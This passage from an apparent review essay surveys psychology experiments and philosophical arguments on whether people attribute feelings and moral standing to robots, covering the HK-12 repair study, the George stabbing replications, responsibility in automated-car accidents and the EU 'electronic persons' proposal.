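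Responsibility is Todayama's main example. As cars become more automated, there may be fewer accidents overall, but more of the remaining ones will be nobody's fault, even in principle. Todayama proposes weakening the concept of responsibility or even doing without it, by identifying its useful functions and designing something else to serve them. Todayama finds one such function, deciding who should make amends to the victim, and suggests that insurance could largely replace punishment. Other reasons for the change are that science casts doubt on the picture of humans as free and reflective agents, that looking for someone to blame makes it harder to find out why an accident happened, and that too much emphasis on responsibility makes people punish themselves and each other.

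The car studies are relevant to how acceptable such a reform would be. People in the 2021 study already separated the duty to put things right from fault, roughly as Todayama wants. But in the 2017 study, those who held the manufacturer responsible wanted sales halted as well as compensation paid, and an insurance payment would provide only the compensation.

These are Todayama's proposals, and Karasawa's own report is more conservative. It provisionally concludes that morality needs the concept of free will, in a form consistent with science, and leaves open how to preserve responsibility if free will turns out not to exist.

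### "Electronic persons" and what people would accept

The European Parliament's proposal for "electronic persons" was also an attempt to deal with responsibility by inventing a category. The Legal Affairs Committee, which drafted it, wanted the European Commission to consider the new status as a long-term option for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The full Parliament adopted the text in February 2017. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020, the Parliament said in a resolution on AI liability that AI systems did not need legal personality.

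The stated purpose of "electronic person" status was to make robots liable for the damage they cause, although the name suggests rights. An electronic person would have been more like a corporation than an animal. The car studies are therefore more relevant to the proposal than HK-12 is, but they give it little support, because participants looked to the manufacturer for a remedy. Many people would probably see a law that let a company pass its liability to its own product as a way to avoid responsibility.

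Tanibe and Karasawa think such reactions should inform the law. In the 2017 paper they argue that rules on AI need to be socially acceptable, which requires evidence about how people judge. But they don't think public opinion should decide the matter. They doubt, for instance, that the law could hold a manufacturer liable when the AI did not cause the accident, even though some of their participants held the manufacturer responsible in that case. Tanibe states that this research answers factual questions about people's judgments and does not settle what the law or moral norms should be.

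### What people perceive and what robots are owed

None of these papers argues for or against robots having moral rights. Philosophers who take a position disagree about whether the psychologists' findings are relevant.

On an interest-based account, they are mostly irrelevant. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, holds that a being has moral status if and only if it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how they treat it. Only sentient beings, those capable of pleasant or unpleasant experiences, have interests. A car needs oil to run properly, but it has no interests because nothing matters to it. A robot that felt frustrated at getting a child to school late would have interests, even without bodily sensations, because it would care about something.

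Tanibe and colleagues asked about pleasure, which is a form of sentience, the capacity that matters on this account. But imagining a repair raised the ratings, although the robot was the same model in every story. Ratings that vary with the observer's own conduct are poor evidence of what the robot can feel. DeGrazia thinks better evidence will be hard to find, because shared ancestry and neuroanatomy help us judge whether animals are conscious, and robots share neither with us. Research on perception could still help by identifying when people are likely to attribute feelings to a robot that has none, or to miss feelings it does have.

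DeGrazia also separates basic moral status from rights, and considers it a promising view that only beings with a sense of their own life story have rights in the full sense. The HK-12 scale combined moral status and rights, so a participant could agree that people should protect the robot from harm but reject the statement that they should treat it as equal to humans, and the difference would be lost in the average.

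The relational account gives perception a much larger role. As Inohara explains, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh objects to deriving moral status from a being's inner properties, because nobody can observe those properties in other humans either. People respond to how others appear and behave, and Coeckelbergh wants ethics to start from such encounters. The Japanese philosopher Shōzō Ōmori expressed a similar idea earlier, writing in 1981 that whether humans or robots have minds depends on how one lives with them, not on what they are in themselves.

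For Coeckelbergh, moral standing arises from relations, and data on how people see robots describe those relations. But it is hard to derive an obligation from that description. Inohara points out that when some people treat robots as companions and others treat them as tools, the relational account offers no obvious way to decide whose experience should count. The HK-12 results raise the same problem on a small scale, because only the actors clearly responded to the repair. It would be odd if the same robot had more moral standing for the person repairing it than for a guest. A defender could reply that relationships develop over years and that half a minute of reading can't create one. That is fair, but it also means that vignette experiments can't do much to support the account.

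David Gunkel, the other leading relational thinker, would find such data less useful. Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, he holds that an ethical response to another comes before any decision about what the other is. On this view, researchers reverse the proper order when they use a questionnaire to establish first whether a robot feels pleasure and then ask about its rights. Relational thinkers don't reject all empirical work, however. Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022) include an article by Jaime Banks on the perceived moral patiency of social robots in their edited collection, *Should Robots Have Standing?*

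Some philosophers make the more modest claim that abusing a robot is wrong because of what it does to the abuser's character. Coeckelbergh has moved closer to this view. It avoids the question of robot minds, but it needs evidence that people who mistreat robots become crueller. The link between psychopathy and low ratings of HK-12 isn't such evidence, because the researchers measured the trait before anyone read the story.

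Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, opposes moral status for robots and has argued that they should be "slaves". Inohara reads this as a warning against humanizing them: robots should remain tools, because building and owning robots that really were like persons would be slavery. Another worry is that money and attention spent on protecting robots could go to humans whose rights are still insecure. DeGrazia sees a similar danger, that the advances that make robots useful might eventually make them sentient, but holds that their moral status would then have to be respected.

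Bryson could use the HK-12 result as evidence that a few sentences about a precious household robot can make some people more reluctant to discard a machine, an effect a manufacturer might exploit. The car studies would also support her position, because they suggest that people still look beyond the machine to its manufacturer when assigning responsibility. But neither finding shows that robots should stay property. That depends on whether concern for robots comes at the expense of humans, which the Tokyo experiments didn't measure.

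## How others have tested these ideas, 2018–2026

The Tokyo team's account of HK-12 is that treating a robot well makes people see more feeling in it, which in turn makes them more concerned about its treatment. Later researchers have tested both links, usually separately and mostly with stories or videos of robots coming to harm. No published study seems to have replicated the helping experiment itself.

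### Harm and perceived pain

Wieringa and colleagues tested the first link most closely by replicating the stabbing story twice, with 429 and 677 participants. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They suspected that the original story had made George unusually easy to sympathize with because it described the robot's emotional abilities at length, so half of their participants read that George could not detect or show emotions. In the second experiment, they also changed the motive. Dr. Richardson was now George's creator and stabbed the robot because he was bored with maintaining it, which made it clearer that he meant to hurt the robot and not a rival.

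The table shows how far participants agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Description of George | Exp. 1, stabbed | Exp. 1, re-oiled | Exp. 2, stabbed | Exp. 2, re-oiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in both experiments (p = .014 and p < .001). The F statistics imply effects of about 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations, smaller than any that Ward and colleagues reported. All the average ratings were well below the midpoint of 4. Most participants denied that George could feel pain, though those who read about the stabbing did so slightly less firmly.

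The description of George's emotional abilities had a larger effect than the stabbing did. But the effect of the stabbing did not differ significantly between the two descriptions, which supports dyadic completion. People seem to see a robot as a victim even when the story says it has no emotional abilities.

The results for other mental capacities are less favourable. Ward and colleagues had found that harm raised perceived mind in general, whereas Wieringa and colleagues found almost no overall change (–0.05 and –0.01 points on the seven-point scale). Their mediation analysis splits this total into an indirect effect through perceived pain and a direct effect, which is whatever remains:

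total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

Experiment 1: –0.05 = –0.18 + 0.13

Experiment 2: –0.01 = –0.21 + 0.20

The indirect effect is the harm-made mind, in which harm raised ratings of pain, and people who rated pain higher also rated everything else higher. The direct effect is that, among people who gave the same pain rating, those who read about the stabbing attributed less mind to George. All four of these effects were statistically significant. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both anthropomorphize and dehumanize a robot when someone harms it. When they analysed the two dimensions separately, the negative effect was significant for experience but not for agency.

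The researchers offer three explanations. People may deny the robot a mind to justify what happened to it, as many do with animals they eat. They may find a robot with feelings eerie and deny its mind to reduce the discomfort. Or they may at first see the robot as a victim and then correct that reaction on reflection. To support the last explanation, the researchers cite evidence that people see fewer victims in apparently harmless wrongs when they have time to think than when they must answer quickly. Their own participants had plenty of time, so the experiments can't separate the two stages. Putting some readers under time pressure would help.

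The negative direct effect could also arise without dehumanization. Some people rate robots higher than others do on pain and everything else, whatever the story says. In the mediation analysis, higher pain ratings would therefore predict higher ratings on the other measures. If harm raised only the pain ratings, the missing increase would appear as a negative direct effect. This explanation fits the Tokyo team's account fairly well, because harm would mainly affect the capacity that a victim needs, just as helping HK-12 affected pleasure more clearly than experience as a whole.

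*Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022) reported a similar split in two online experiments on how much people like robots. Showing a robot in a harmful situation increased empathy and, through empathy, liking, but the effect on liking that did not go through empathy was negative.

### Kind treatment

The version of the George story without harm also includes a kind act, with Dr. Richardson looking after the robot. Participants rated re-oiling George at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale from extremely wrong to extremely right, close to the Tokyo participants' rating of repairing HK-12. So these experiments compare cruelty with care and include no story in which nothing morally relevant happens. The overall ratings of perceived mind were about equal, which is consistent with care and cruelty both raising perceived mind or with neither having any effect.

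Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, came closer to testing kindness. They cite the HK-12 experiment and ask whether kind intentions might make people see a mind as effectively as harmful ones. Each of their 253 participants saw one computer-generated picture of a human or robotic face, with a hand pointing a taser at it or offering it a flower. In half of the pictures, the face had a burn.

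The burn increased perceived experience (p = .01), but the choice between taser and flower made no significant difference (p = .113). Küster and Swiderska point out that dyadic completion predicts no difference, because kind and hostile acts should both lead people to perceive a patient. The result therefore does not necessarily count against the idea that intentions matter. A picture without any hand would have shown whether the flower had an effect. All the participants were observers, so the study did not test the Tokyo finding about actors.

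The theory does not easily explain the effect of the burn, which raised ratings whether the hand held a taser or a flower. People may have inferred from the injury that the face could feel pain. Swiderska and Küster (2018), in *Avatars in Pain*, had already found that facial wounds increase perceived mind. Most of the increase in the 2020 experiment seems to come from the human face. Based on averages of the published group means, the burn added about 0.8 points to the human's ratings and 0.2 to the robot's, although this difference was not significant. Ward and colleagues would instead have predicted that harm would reduce the mind people see in a human. Perhaps some participants took the computer-generated human for another artificial character.

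Kindness did reduce scores on a dehumanization scale. For the robot, they fell from about 5.1 with the taser to 4.1 with the flower. However, some items on the scale concern treating someone as an object or a means to an end, so participants may have been describing what the hand was doing.

The moral ratings fit the Tokyo team's suggestion that observers did not see the repair as a moral act. Küster and Swiderska found that people rated offering a flower to the human at 5.07 out of 7 and to the robot at 4.35, barely above the midpoint. Wieringa and colleagues found a related pattern in their second experiment, where participants thought Dr. Richardson slightly kinder for re-oiling a robot that showed emotions than for re-oiling one that didn't (3.40 against 3.06 out of 5). Their first experiment showed no such difference.

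A replication of the helping effect would need roughly 190 to 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, about seven to ten times as many as in the original HK-12 actor groups. This assumes that helping has an effect about as large as harm had in Wieringa and colleagues' experiments.

### Perceived feeling and moral concern

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on the second link in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They asked 975 American adults about 14 AI systems (including ChatGPT, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a robotic puppy named Jennie) and 12 other entities, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100. They measured experience by asking about pain and pleasure, and moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

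Among the AIs, each 10-point increase in perceived experience was associated with 4.3 more points of moral patiency, and each 10-point increase in perceived agency with 2.0 more. Perceived experience was therefore the better predictor, as the Tokyo account requires. Jennie scored highest on both experience (16.9) and moral patiency (35.9), and the Roomba lowest on both (4.9 and 18.4). But every AI ranked below an ant in moral patiency, and experience and agency together explained only 18% of the variation in it. The four highest-ranked AIs all had physical bodies, which may affect moral patiency independently of perceived mind.

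Agency's separate contribution is relevant to Karasawa's grant report because it suggests that autonomy and feeling may each lead people to have some concern for a machine. Agency was also more closely related to moral patiency for AIs than for the other entities. These findings are all correlational, like those of the 2007 survey.

Ladak and colleagues also found that people assigned a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee (54.6 out of 100). This looks different from the Tokyo car studies, in which people did not seem to hold the AI itself responsible. Participants may have been thinking partly of Tesla the company. The researchers think this is unlikely, but accept that their two questions can't fully separate a machine from its makers.

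Children see more feeling in robots than adults do. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, told 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults a story in which a boy pushes Drew over and calls Drew a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the version. Participants rated Drew's feelings and how much each act hurt, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

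| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel, children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Capacity to feel, adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Hurt by the acts, children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Hurt by the acts, adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Children thought the robot was hurt nearly as much as the boy, while adults thought it was hurt about as much as the toy bear. Across three studies with 415 children, older children were less likely to attribute feelings to robots and gave them less moral standing. The second link predicts this, but other things children learn about machines as they grow up could also explain it. Some younger children may also have applied a simple rule that pushing hurts. When the researchers counted only yes or no answers, children no longer distinguished between the boy, the robot and the bear.

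Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or interacted with the same humanoid robot. Those who thought it could feel emotion were more likely to say it had a mind. Ratings of its social and moral abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not predict this answer. The result supports the Tokyo team's emphasis on feeling, but the analysis doesn't cover moral concern.

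In the George experiments, Wieringa and colleagues went beyond correlation by varying the robot's emotional abilities to change how much feeling participants perceived in it. Among participants who read about the stabbing, the emotional description raised pain ratings by 0.86 points in the first experiment and 1.16 in the second. It had much less effect on how wrong the stabbing seemed. The averages were in the expected direction, but the interaction was not significant in either experiment (p = .079 and .082). Two nearly significant results in the same direction may reflect a small real effect. Even so, a clear increase in perceived pain produced little additional condemnation, which is probably the most direct evidence against a strong version of the second link. A defender could reply that stabbing a robot out of envy or boredom looks bad whatever the robot feels, and that perceived feeling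 might have more effect on views about the robot's rights or on reluctance to discard it.

Wieringa and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment, in which people hesitated more to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading a story about its preferences and experiences. The experiment measured behaviour toward a physical object. But a personal story may also make a robot familiar and likeable, so perceived feeling may not explain the hesitation.

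### Concern for a robot that feels nothing

Several of these studies suggest that people can object to a robot being mistreated without believing that it suffers. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, the statistical model predicts a moral patiency score of about 17 out of 100 for an AI that a participant credits with no agency or experience. On a four-step scale, the adults in the study by Reinecke and colleagues rated the robot as 1.5 points less hurt than the boy, but wanted only 0.4 points less punishment for the culprit.

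In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to real footage of robots being mistreated. Each of the 201 participants watched one of three 35-second videos, which showed a person breaking the legs off a spider-like robot, people kicking a two-legged robot, or people hitting, shoving and taunting a humanoid one. Participants reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). Software that analysed their faces through webcams detected more anger for the two-legged robot than for either of the others, although participants had reported similar anger about it and the humanoid.

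These differences may not be due to the robots' appearance alone, since each robot was abused in a different way. The study also can't test whether abuse makes a robot seem more able to feel, because no one watched a robot being treated normally and the researchers did not measure perceived feelings on a scale. The written answers are more informative. Some viewers of the spider video said that the robot had no feelings but that they felt sad for it anyway, and one called this reaction irrational. People who watched the more humanlike robots often condemned the abuser's character.

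*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) apparently uses the same group of people and so adds no independent evidence about anger, since the sample size, average age, gender split and average anger are all the same. The new analysis compares participants who give more weight to care and fairness with those who give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The first group was more willing to be physically near the robots, but the groups did not differ reliably in how they responded to the three types.

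Perceived feeling played some part in the answers about legal protection. People who saw the spider mostly rejected special protection and said that property law was enough. Among those who saw a more humanlike robot and gave more weight to loyalty and authority, about 40% supported some protection. Those who gave more weight to care and fairness often made protection conditional, for instance on robots becoming sentient. People may therefore feel anger without believing a robot has feelings, but still want evidence of feelings before granting it rights. The average score on the HK-12 rights scale would not show this difference.

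Participants in the George experiments also commonly condemned the abuser's character. Wieringa and colleagues found that readers thought Dr. Richardson much less helpful and caring in general when he stabbed the robot. This is evidence of what onlookers infer about such a person, but it doesn't establish how he would treat humans.

### Meeting the robot first

In most of these studies, as in the HK-12 experiment, participants never met the robots. *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* (2019) is an exception. In this experiment, 25 students in Japan each interacted with a robot that either behaved in a relational, sociable way or did not. The researchers then told the students about the robot's disposal and asked what they thought of it.

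Students who had expected more rapport with the robot were more likely to reason about it as having mental states and as a social and moral other. Those who had expected little rapport saw the robot more as a social other when it was sociable than when it was unsociable. The abstract reports no such effect on seeing it as a moral other.

This is the nearest anyone has come to the situation the Tokyo team asked about, in which people consider the disposal of a robot they know. It suggests that perceived mind and moral concern are also related outside a story. But the researchers didn't assign the students' expectations, so students who already liked robots may have given higher answers throughout. All the students learned of the disposal, so the experiment can't show whether the news changed how they saw the robot. The experiment had only 25 students in two conditions, and the analysis divided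 them again by expectation, so each comparison involves only a handful of students.

### Japanese and American participants

Ikari, Sato and colleagues' *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* gives some reason to doubt that the HK-12 participants' answers would be typical outside Japan. The researchers asked 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan to judge 13 ways of mistreating a robot, such as shooting at it with a pellet gun. Japanese participants rated the mistreatment 0.54 standard deviations less acceptable. The Americans scored higher on empathy for other people, so the Japanese participants' stronger disapproval seems to be specific to robots.

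Average scores for animistic habits and for anthropomorphism hardly differed between the countries, despite the popular explanation that Japanese people are more animistic, or readier to see life or a soul in objects. People with stronger tendencies of this kind showed more concern for robots in Japan (β = .19) and slightly less in the United States (β = –.06). In the United States, concern was lower among people who saw humans as the centre of the world (β = –.22).

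These are differences in general attitudes, and Ikari and colleagues did not test whether helping a robot changes them. The effect of helping could be stronger in Japan, if even a small act of kindness brings out an existing readiness to treat objects as companions. It could also be weaker there, because people who already object to mistreating robots have less room to change.

Differences between the participants, including their country, could also explain part of the apparent contrast between responses to help and harm. The Tokyo observers who did not respond to a kind act were Japanese, while the observers who responded to harm in the two replications were English speakers from an online panel, mostly in Western countries according to Wieringa and colleagues. Running the HK-12 and George stories in both countries, with a neutral version of each, would separate the effect of the act from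 the effect of the country.
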